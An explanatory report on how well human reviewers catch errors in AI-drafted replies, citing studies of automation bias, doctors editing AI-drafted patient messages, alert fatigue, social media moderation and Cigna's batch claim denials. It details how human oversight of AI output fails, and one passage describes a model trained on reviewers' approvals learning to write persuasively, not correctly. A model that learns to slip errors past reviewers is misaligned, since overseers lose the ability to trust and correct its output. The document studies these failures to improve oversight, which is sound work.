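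Participants answered 55% of questions correctly on their own and 71% after talking to the model, which would have scored 75% alone. Every participant had exactly one question on which the model's original answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 got that question right, a detection rate of 37.5%. This rate overstates how well they detected errors, because in 20 of those 72 cases the model had switched to the correct answer during the chat. The overall score implies that participants also got about 100 questions wrong that the model had answered correctly, so their checking introduced more errors than it corrected.

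The first study's participants were laypeople who could consult only the model. The second study therefore had 106 freelancers research each of 48 questions online for about 20 minutes, after showing them a model's answer and reasoning. Half of them also received the model's suggestions on what to look up. Participants scored 73% with the suggestions and 74% without, again slightly below the model's 75%. Research made both groups more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suspect that finding support for one claim in an answer made participants trust its conclusion more.

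Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and scored 73%. Two of them beat all 106 participants who had seen the model's answers, and two did worse than almost everyone. The group is too small to prove much, but seeing the draft first may do some reviewers more harm than good.

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people and a model together did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that part of the advantage probably came from participants who had knowledge the model lacked. A pharmacist has that kind of knowledge too, but her advantage shrinks as models get better at pharmacology. She could still add information the model doesn't have, such as the patient's records.

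Even doctors trained to use AI critically can be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using AI critically, diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

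That average includes the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the wrong advice lowered scores by about 23 points on each case it affected. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, studied a setting closer to live conversation. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and in some of them an AI system displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. Doctors included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the system and 62.3% without it. When the system's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first choice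 matched it 55.8% of the time.

Doctors who couldn't see the wrong suggestion still made the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time, and the difference between that rate and the rate among doctors who saw it could be due to chance. The doctors who saw the suggestion may therefore not have been trusting it blindly. Some cases mislead both doctors and machines, and a reviewer who shares the model's blind spots will approve its errors however carefully she reads.

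The doctors in both trials were making their own diagnoses with AI advice, which is more engaging than approving text they didn't write all day. Wrong advice was also far more common than one case in 200. The trials therefore can't supply a detection rate for the example service, though I expect neither difference to favour the chat reviewer.

### Whether reviewing wears reviewers down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI damages the skills it requires. They start from what Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983, that the more a machine does, the less its operator practises and the less prepared she is when the machine fails. A pharmacist who spends all week approving drafts gives less advice of her own, so she may get worse at judging advice.

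Their position paper reports no new experiment. It collects evidence from others that heavy users of AI lose skills, that developers stop reading what they approve, and that people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker brain connectivity. Most of this evidence concerns people who use AI to do their work, including users of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. A professional whose job is to find errors might keep her skills longer, or lose them faster out of boredom. It is reasonable to infer that overseeing AI itself causes lasting decline, but nobody has tested this by following chat reviewers for a year.

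Mitchell and colleagues also predict that a feedback loop could develop. If developers train a model on reviewers' approvals, and tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, the model may learn to write smoothly instead of correctly. The pharmacist, for example, corrected three faulty replies in a week and approved nine others. Training on her decisions would discourage the three kinds of mistake she noticed and reward the nine she missed. Her detection rate would then fall even if she stayed as skilled and alert as on her first day.

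One objection is that people will adapt to AI as they adapted to search engines. One reply is that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. Another is that the systems are changing faster than people can adjust. The first reply applies less to chat, where the reviewer does evaluate a text. The second seems right, because a reviewer who has learned one model's typical mistakes has to start again when the operator replaces that model.

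### Remedies, and which ones fit a live reply

If a pharmacist reviewing an AI's answer decides what she would advise before she reads it, the answer can't anchor her. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) found that designs of this kind reduced overreliance on AI, though participants liked them less. Participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' studies also recorded a judgement first, but this didn't prevent overreliance, presumably because most had little knowledge to base it on. The method suits experts, and it can be quick. While the model drafts a reply to a question about ibuprofen, the pharmacist could read the question and click "yes", "no" or "depends". If she clicks "no" and the draft says yes, the software can point out the conflict.

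Reviewers could be required to explain each approval, to prevent rubber-stamping. In the second wave of Recchia and colleagues' online-research study, 39 participants had to write down their reasons and earned $15 for each correct answer, but their confidence in wrong answers still rose. The study didn't isolate the effect of writing reasons, but it gives little reason to expect that requiring them would help. If writing a one-sentence reason took 15 seconds, the example service would need about 70 more reviewers on shift.

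Explanations from the AI don't seem to help people catch its errors. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and image-based explanations didn't significantly reduce the harm. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing doctors the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect of its biased answers either.

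An argument against the draft may be more useful. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, participants who read the model's arguments for both possible answers did better on the questions the model had got wrong, although their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. A second model could write a short objection to each draft, such as "he takes lisinopril", which the pharmacist could read in a few seconds. But if the second model also misses the lisinopril, the lack of an objection may reassure her.

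In an experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been told that the AI made errors said afterwards that they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those who had not been told. A warning doesn't delay a chat, but professional reviewers already know that the AI makes mistakes. Hiring people who distrust AI may not help much, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that wrong AI classifications influenced most doctors' decisions whatever their attitude to AI.

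**Rotation and breaks.** Mackworth's results support shorter review periods. Changing reviewers between conversations doesn't lengthen the user's wait, but it requires more staff. If each person reviewed for four hours a shift instead of six, the example service would need 417 reviewers on duty instead of 280. They could spend their remaining hours advising patients directly, which might also keep their skills up. Rotation addresses only fatigue, and a rested reviewer still has to find rare faults in persuasive drafts.

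The software could highlight the parts of a draft that are most likely to be wrong, but the benefit depends on how it chooses them. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) tested highlights in AI-written computer code with 30 programmers. Highlighting words to which the model had assigned a low probability gave no benefit, while highlighting those that a separate model predicted programmers would change led to faster work and better-aimed edits. Highlights take no extra time to read and may save some. But people overlook what the aid doesn't flag, as Skitka's participants showed. A model that failed to account for lisinopril would assign a high probability to the ibuprofen, so the software would highlight nothing in that draft.

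Reviewers miss some errors because they respond too quickly, so the software could hold each approved reply for another three seconds and show a "cancel" button. This would take little effort to add and suits live chat well. It can help only when the reviewer notices the mistake almost immediately, and the evidence for it comes from studies of people searching images.

An operator can make errors less rare by planting known ones, and can tell reviewers when they miss them. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having them work in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. This looks more like people becoming more willing to report a target than getting better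 at recognizing one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen every image, so it may be a cheaper substitute for a second reader but isn't clearly more effective.

Reviewers can practise on planted errors in old conversations between live ones, so the practice doesn't have to delay anyone. To raise the share of faulty replies from 0.5% to 5%, the pharmacist would need about 114 planted faulty replies on top of the 2,400 replies she reads in a week, which adds less than 5% to her work. If she follows whole conversations, the operator has to plant whole conversations too, which takes longer, and she may learn to recognise them.

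The planted faults also measure her detection rate, which her ordinary log can't do. If she catches 60% of 114, the margin of error is about nine percentage points. That is precise enough to tell within a week whether she catches most faults or only a quarter of them, provided the planted ones are as hard to spot as the real ones.

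## Evidence from medicine: drafted patient messages and software alerts

Many American clinicians already do a job much like the pharmacist's. Patients write to them through an online portal about symptoms, medicines and test results, and a language model drafts the reply. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version at UC San Diego Health. The draft usually appeared within a minute of the patient's message, and the doctor could click "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply". No reply went out until the doctor pressed send. More than 100 health systems use similar tools, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The workload is growing, with patient-written messages up 153% between 2020 and 2025, according to *Patient messages to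 providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026).

Among real services, doctors' review of drafted patient messages comes closest to review before delivery under good conditions. The reviewer is a licensed professional who can open the patient's record and can rewrite or discard the draft. She can take several minutes over a hard case because the patient isn't waiting at a screen. The reply goes out under her name, so she is answerable for it. If doctors still miss most errors under these conditions, a chat reviewer with 60 seconds is unlikely to do better, although the chat reviewer would have the advantage of no other work, while doctors fit these messages in between appointments.

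### Four faulty drafts

A 2025 study by Joshua Biro and colleagues, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, tested how many errors doctors catch in this work. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Fourteen drafts were sound and four contained a serious error. One misspelled a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

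Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only five noticed the problem with the child. The average doctor missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, though one doctor corrected all of them.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least another 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that checked its records for rubber-stamping would count those edits as evidence of careful review.

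Nineteen of the doctors found the drafts helpful, 18 trusted them and 15 believed they were safe to use. Only one doctor in the study had caught every error, so at least 14 of those 15 had just sent a patient a message containing one.

A detection rate of one-third falls short of the test, which requires catching more than half the faults. If the example service's reviewers did equally well, 333 of the day's 500 faulty replies would still reach users. But 20 doctors and four errors are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If seven of 20 doctors catch an error, the true rate for that error could plausibly be between 18% and 57%, and another set of four errors might have been much easier or harder to spot.

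The study was also a simulation. The doctors may have been less careful than usual because no real patient was at risk, or more careful because researchers were watching. Four in 18 drafts had faults, a higher rate than in the example service. A doctor who sees only one bad draft a week might miss a larger share of bad drafts than these 20 doctors did.

No comparison group answered the same messages without a draft. Some of the doctors who missed the ketoacidosis might have thought of a stomach bug anyway, just as Spanish family doctors often reached the AI's wrong diagnosis without seeing it. The patient gets the same bad advice in either case, but hiding the draft until the doctor has formed her own view would help only if the draft had misled her.

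The study does give one reason to keep people involved. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the doctors caught omissions about as often as plain factual errors. The AI checkers they tested on clinical notes were much worse at catching omissions. The checkers scored notes with an added or altered fact below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time, but did so for notes with a missing fact only 50% to 63% of the time, where chance is 50%. The draft about ibuprofen has this kind of error, since each sentence in it is reasonable but the warning about lisinopril is missing.

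### What an unedited draft could do

In *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 100 messages from imaginary cancer patients and draft a reply to each. An oncologist checked the messages for realism. Six cancer specialists in Boston rated how harmful the drafts could be if sent uncorrected. They saw a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%) and a risk of death in one. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the problem was.

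If doctors missed two-thirds of drafts like these, about one reply in 20 would still be dangerous after review. This estimate is rough because it combines two studies with different messages and doctors.

The specialists also answered the messages themselves before they saw any drafts. Their own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts averaged 169 and the edited versions averaged 160. The edited versions resembled the drafts in content as well as length. For example, the drafts were less likely than the doctors' own replies to tell the patient to come in and more likely to suggest ways to manage the problem at home. Agreement between doctors was 0.10 for their own replies and 0.52 for the edited versions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

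This could be an improvement, because patients of different doctors would get more consistent advice, and the specialists thought most of the drafts were acceptable. It also means the model was making some of the medical decisions. The researchers hadn't told the specialists where the drafts came from, so trust in AI may not be the explanation. Giving a busy person a finished text may be enough to influence what they write.

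These ratings date from 2023, and drafts have improved since. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written each one. Drafts from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both old models by now, averaged 4.27 and 4.39 out of 5. Those from the drafting tool made by Epic, a large supplier of health records software, averaged 2.95. The clinicians also expected the newer models' drafts to need less editing. The researchers did not measure safety or plant errors in the drafts, so we still don't know whether doctors catch a smaller share of the mistakes in better drafts, as the research on rare faults would predict.

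### Drafts in everyday use

Doctors at work trust drafts less than Biro's volunteers did. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks in summer 2023. When a draft was available, the average clinician started from it 20% of the time. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports almost the same figure, 19.4%, for 75 health professionals in New York. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, including one in which clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

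Doctors in these clinics usually ignored the draft and wrote their own reply. That protects patients well against bad drafts, but low use doesn't show that doctors had read the drafts and found mistakes, since many were simply too long or had the wrong tone.

A later Stanford study, *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), compared the drafts that clinicians used with the ones they discarded. An AI checker reviewed 1,570 drafts, of which clinicians had used 132, and found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded one. Clinicians were good at avoiding drafts with the wrong patient's data or an incomplete answer. Subtler errors, such as failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used.

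Reviewers who notice obvious faults and let plausible ones through would produce that pattern, but the evidence for it is weak. The share of drafts with a missed referral to urgent care was only 1.1 percentage points higher, which is one or two of the 132 drafts. In a test, the checker's labels exactly matched a physician's on only half of the messages.

Hospitals bought these tools to save time, but reviewing the drafts seems to have used up most of the saving. At UC San Diego, access to drafts increased doctors' reading time before replying by 21.8% and the length of their replies by 17.9%, but didn't significantly change the time they spent writing. Clinicians at Stanford saved no time either. In a hospital that works in a language other than English, clinicians used drafts for 58% of messages. Those who kept much of the text wrote faster, but longer reading cancelled the gain, according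 to *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*. More recently, *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) reported no drop in clinicians' after-hours work.

The Stanford clinicians' average score for mental workload fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and they reported less exhaustion, though fewer than half of them completed both surveys. If drafts make the work feel easier without making it faster, the reduced effort may explain both why doctors like them and why they miss errors in them.

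Reviewers spent some of their effort on text that no patient needed. In New York the system drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that received no response. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) describes a study in which messages interpreting clinical findings took the most time each, but scheduling edits took the most time in total because they were so frequent. An operator could reduce the time spent on scheduling edits by having the software insert appointment times from the clinic's calendar, so that doctors can focus on medical advice.

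By default, UC San Diego ended each reply that began as a model's draft with a statement telling the patient that part of it was generated automatically and that the named doctor had "reviewed and edited" it. Tai-Seale and colleagues print one example in which the draft already contains this statement before any doctor has changed it. A patient would read the same statement whether the doctor had spent five minutes on the reply or sent it immediately.

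### How much doctors would change

A Dartmouth study shows why review can't be measured by how much reviewers edit. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) drew on 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at a rural health system. It compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written independently, using a trained model to match them sentence by sentence. For each draft, the study measured the share of its content that the clinician would keep and the share of the clinician's reply that it already covered. It combined these into one score by taking their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the smaller number.

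The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.26. A clinician would have kept about 20% of its text, and the kept text would have covered about 43% of the reply she wanted. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the score as a 26% reduction in editing.

They then treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, and it scored only 0.24. Clinicians' replies differ so much that even a safe draft from a colleague would need heavy editing. An operator therefore can't use the number of edits to judge whether drafts are sound.

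Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) warns that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing a reply themselves. That may well be true of long drafts, but the study estimated edits and did not time physicians, and the hospital never used these drafts with real patients.

The study also found that small models without special instructions asked about symptoms in only 2% of their replies and about medicines in 5%, compared with 36% and 30% for clinicians. The models were also far more likely to propose a treatment. For example, when a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug wrote that she felt constantly nauseous, the AI draft suggested that the drug might require some changes to her diet, while the physician asked if she could be pregnant. Instructions that listed what a good reply contains raised the models' rate of symptom questions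 to 26%, so better design can fix much of this problem before any reviewer sees the draft.

### Warnings that doctors ignore

Prescribing software reverses the roles by checking the doctor's decision. When she enters a prescription, the software compares it with the patient's allergies, test results and other medicines, and displays a warning if it finds a conflict, such as ibuprofen for a patient on lisinopril. She can then change the prescription or override the warning.

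Doctors override a large share of these warnings. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, reports override rates between 49% and 96% in the early research. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), by Karen Nanji and colleagues, covers 157,483 warnings from 2009 to 2011. Clinicians overrode 52.6% of them, and reviewers who checked a sample considered 53% of the overrides appropriate. By these figures, clinicians overrode roughly a quarter of all the warnings without good reason.

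A high override rate isn't a failure in itself. In Nanji's study, 92% of overrides of allergy warnings were appropriate, perhaps because many recorded allergies are mild or out of date. However, only 12% of overrides of warnings about kidney function were appropriate.

Inappropriate overrides of medication alerts can be dangerous. Adrian Wong and colleagues, in *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit* (2018), judged 82% of overrides appropriate. They found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

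Frequent false alarms teach people to dismiss true ones. If 19 of every 20 warnings don't matter and each takes ten seconds to read, a doctor spends more than three minutes reading for each one that does. If she closes them all unread, she saves nearly all of that time and is right about 95% of them. She rarely hears about the patients who came to harm, so her experience seems to confirm that the warnings are useless. Jessica Ancker and colleagues, in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit.

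This is called alert fatigue, the reverse of automation bias. Doctors learn to accept drafts because most are right and to reject warnings because most are pointless. In both cases they rely on how often the machine is right instead of examining the case in front of them, so they accept a wrong draft or reject a warning that matters. The same doctor could make both mistakes. Doctors don't always reject bad warnings, however. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which wrong alerts led clinicians to make more prescribing errors.

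Alert fatigue matters for chat because an obvious way to help reviewers is to have software flag suspicious drafts. If reviewers look closely only at flagged drafts, then

detection rate = share of faulty drafts flagged × share of those that reviewers correct.

Suppose the software flags 300 of the example service's 500 faulty drafts, along with 4,000 correct ones. Only about one flag in 14 would mark a real fault. If this led reviewers to dismiss half of the true flags, they would catch 150 of the 500 faulty drafts, or 30%. That is slightly below the rate for Biro's doctors, who had no flags.

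Fewer and better-graded warnings help. In *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (2009), Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared a hospital that graded its warnings by severity with one that displayed them all the same way. Doctors accepted 29% of moderately severe warnings at the first hospital and 10% at the second. They accepted 34% of the most severe warnings at the second hospital and all of them at the first, but only because the software there didn't let them continue otherwise.

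Forcing people to comply with a warning can also be risky. Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a warning that doctors could hardly bypass when they prescribed an antibiotic together with warfarin, a blood thinner. Doctors dropped the combination in 57% of cases, compared with 14% under the usual procedure. The researchers ended the trial early because the warning had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

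### Where people and machines do better

Reviewers of dictated medical notes do far better than Biro's doctors. According to *For the record*, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, which implies that it removed about 88% of them. But errors in these notes are common, so reviewers expect them, and a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. The reviewer can also compare the text with what the doctor said, whereas the pharmacist has no correct version of the ibuprofen reply to compare with the draft. The time allowed is also different. Clinicians in one simulation spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each AI-drafted note.

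A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women provides the best evidence that people can work well with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

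The trial measured detection by following the women until their next screening. Its detection rate is

cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + cancers found before the next one).

Screening detected 338 of 420 cancers (80.5%) with AI support and 262 of 355 (73.8%) without it. False alarms were no more common with AI. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that AI support reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

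This finding is compatible with the experiment in which wrong AI suggestions greatly reduced radiologists' accuracy. Radiologists may follow a machine's mistakes and still do better overall if the mistakes are rare enough and the machine finds tumours they would have missed.

Reading a mammogram with AI support also differs from approving a draft. The radiologist examines the original image and makes her own decision, while the reviewer of a draft starts from what the AI wrote. Scans with high risk scores get a second reader, and cancer is less rare among them. A woman recalled by mistake has further tests before anyone treats her, whereas a chat user may act on a wrong reply within minutes.

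The trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working alone, so it shows the effect of adding AI to human reading. To measure the effect of adding human review to AI, it would have needed a third group in which the AI read the mammograms alone. The result supports giving professionals good AI tools, but it doesn't show that a professional's approval makes an AI's output safer.

### From the clinic inbox to live chat

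The doctors in Biro's study missed most errors even though no one was waiting at a screen for their replies, so slowing a chat to their pace wouldn't be enough to make review effective. The exact detection rate of one-third doesn't carry over to chat because it depends on the study's four particular errors. Chat reviewers will probably encounter errors less often and have less time, which should lower their detection rate. But an operator can train them for this one task and test them with planted errors, which a busy clinic seldom does for its doctors.

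The inbox studies also suggest that 60 seconds per reply is optimistic for medical advice. The Stanford clinicians took an average of 268 seconds to read and answer a message, though they wrote most of the replies themselves. At that pace the example service would need about 1,240 reviewers on shift instead of 280. Doctors at UC San Diego typically took about 90 seconds.

The main protection in the inbox was that doctors ignored four drafts in five and wrote their own replies, which would take a lot of work to copy. If the example service's pharmacists did the same, they would write 80,000 replies a day. At a minute and a half each, that would take 2,000 hours, more than the 1,667 hours needed to review every draft. An operator would put heavy pressure on them to accept more drafts, which would put them in the same position as Biro's doctors.

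Doctors may also know the patient, and they can look up a medicine he forgot to mention. A reviewer for a public chatbot usually has only what the user has typed, but the chatbot can ask for more during a live chat. A question about other medicines may delay a portal patient's advice by a day, while the man with the bad back can answer it in a few seconds. If the chatbot asks him what else he takes before it recommends a painkiller, it may never draft the bad advice that the pharmacist could miss.

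## Evidence from content moderation and insurance claims

Social media moderators already work at roughly the pace that a live chat reviewer would need. Paul Barrett's *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (2020), a New York University report based partly on interviews with former Facebook moderators, says that about 15,000 people, most of whom worked for contractors, then policed Facebook and Instagram. Users and software together reported more than three million items a day on Facebook alone.

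### A moderator's shift

Each moderator worked through a queue, such as pornography or hate speech. The software showed one item at a time, and the moderator compared it with Facebook's written policy. He then clicked "ignore", "delete" or "disturbing" (which hid the item behind a warning) and chose a reason from a long menu. Quality auditors checked this work and recorded an error if they disagreed with either the decision or the reason.

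Christopher Gray, who moderated in Dublin, told Barrett that the contractor expected him to spend 30 to 60 seconds on a ticket, which came to 600 to 800 tickets a shift. When the queue backed up, he handled 1,000. Facebook said its contractors didn't enforce quotas and encouraged reviewers to take as long as they needed.

Many of Gray's tickets were pictures, which people can often judge at a glance, but text took longer. Valera Zaicev checked possible threats and hate speech from the former Soviet republics. His target was at first 60 to 80 tickets a day, which allowed at least six minutes each. The contractor later raised it to 350, or about 80 seconds each, and he says the quality of the work fell. He had also lost daily contact with Facebook's own experts on the region, so the faster pace may not be the only cause.

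Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that moderators made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. If they reviewed three million items a day, they made at least 300,000 mistakes daily. That rate is perhaps tolerable for reported items, many of which do break the rules. It would be disastrous for the example service, where reviewers who misjudged a tenth of the replies would make 10,000 mistakes a day. Only 500 of those replies are faulty, so at least 9,500 of the mistakes would be objections to correct replies.

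Facebook's audit scores suggested fewer mistakes than Zuckerberg's company-wide figure. The company generally set its moderation sites a goal of 98% accuracy, and Gray says he lost his job when his score slipped to the mid-90s, which was still better than Zuckerberg's figure implied. The two figures probably measure different things, and the audit scores were unreliable anyway because moderators could dispute each error. Clifford Jeudy, who worked in Florida, estimates that he got two-thirds of the errors marked against him overturned. These audits measure whether a moderator agrees with an auditor, who may know no more about the subject than the moderator.

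Human moderators caught context that software missed. When the platforms sent moderators home in March 2020 and relied more on automated screening, they warned that the software would remove too much content for this reason.

### Approving comments before publication

Nearly all content moderation happens after publication. A post goes live at once, and a moderator sees it only if a user or software flags it. Zaicev complained that material moderators wrongly left up could go viral before anyone reviewed it again. But platforms accept this because they could never hire enough moderators to review posts before publication.

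Some news sites approve readers' comments before publishing them. The New York Times said in 2016 that its 14 moderators reviewed about 11,000 comments a day. That is nearly 800 each, the top of Gray's range, even if all 14 worked every day. To keep the volume manageable, the paper opened only about a tenth of its articles to comments. It expanded that to about a quarter in 2017, with the help of Google software that sorted comments by how likely moderators were to reject them.

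Prior approval therefore limited how much readers could say and delayed each comment until a moderator reached it. A newspaper can accept both because a comment that appears an hour late still has readers, and people can still read an article when its comments are closed. Advertisers can also wait, so Meta can hold advertisements for 24 hours while software and people check them. An operator that closed nine-tenths of a health chatbot's conversations would leave each reviewer with far fewer messages to check, but it would no longer provide the service people came for.

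### What appeals reveal

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge moderation decisions and requires platforms to publish figures about them. According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures since the law took effect, and platforms reversed 30% of them.

That is a lot of decisions that didn't survive a second look, but it doesn't mean that 30% of all decisions were wrong. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them by mistake. Users appeal half of the mistaken removals and a tenth of the correct ones, which makes 50 + 90 = 140 appeals. If the second reviewer judges every case perfectly, then

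reversal rate = mistaken decisions appealed / all decisions appealed = 50 / 140 = 36%.

The reversal rate is higher than the 10% error rate because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. If users instead appealed 5% of removals at random, the reversal rate would match the error rate, but 95 of the 100 mistakes would stand.

The second reviewer can also be wrong, or may reverse a decision without examining it. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that hears disputes about social media platforms' decisions. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* reports that more than three-quarters of the centre's early decisions went against the platforms. In some of these cases, the centre ruled for the user by default because the platform hadn't sent the content.

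Moderation decisions often have no outside standard of correctness either. The Commission says that 99% of them in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms. When a platform reverses one of these decisions, it has changed how it interprets its own rule. But a pharmacist can look up whether a drug dose given in a chat is wrong, so chat reviewers should be easier to grade than moderators.

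Platforms' own error figures need equally careful reading. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta states that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. If the total were 200 billion, there could have been just under 200 million wrongful removals. The figure is a share of everything people posted, most of which there was no reason to remove, so readers can infer very little from it about how often removals were mistaken. The example service could likewise advertise that 99.5% of its replies contain no serious error, even if it had no reviewers.

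The number of mistakes can also fall because a company reviews less. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, a Danish report on platform transparency, cites an analysis that found Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. A platform that removes fewer posts will wrongly remove fewer, even if its moderators are no more accurate than before.

Complaints are even weaker evidence for chatbots. Users usually notice when their posts are removed, but someone who gets bad advice about ibuprofen has no reason to complain, because the reply looks helpful.

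### Cigna's doctors

In many American states, a doctor must review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna, one of the largest insurers, carried out that review. Software checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses for each test or treatment. If it wasn't, the claim went to one of Cigna's medical directors, who signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

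Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One director denied 121,000 claims, which would have taken her about 40 hours at that speed. At one minute per claim, it would have taken more than 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work.

Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims than to review them. The system, called PxDx, made it cheap to refuse them because denials could be signed in batches. Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list in 2014 would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the system's development, told ProPublica that Cigna would have to hire many more directors if they reviewed each rejection by hand.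 A chatbot operator has the same incentive to avoid proper review if it costs more than the reply is worth to the company.

Cigna rejects this account. The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* describes PxDx as simple sorting technology for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. The company says it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks this way, that patients have already been treated by then, and that a doctor's office can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

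Part of this defence is reasonable. If a policy covers a test only for listed diagnoses, comparing two codes takes very little time, and a doctor's review and signature may add nothing. But a patient who reads that a medical director found his test unnecessary will assume that she considered his case. Even on Cigna's account, the directors worked from codes and basic claim information, and ProPublica's sources said the directors never opened the patient's file.

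Reading the patient's file could have informed the decision on Nick van Terheyden's claim. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Few patients go that far, and Cigna expected only 5% to appeal a PxDx denial, so a low number of reversals would have proved very little about the quality of the reviews.

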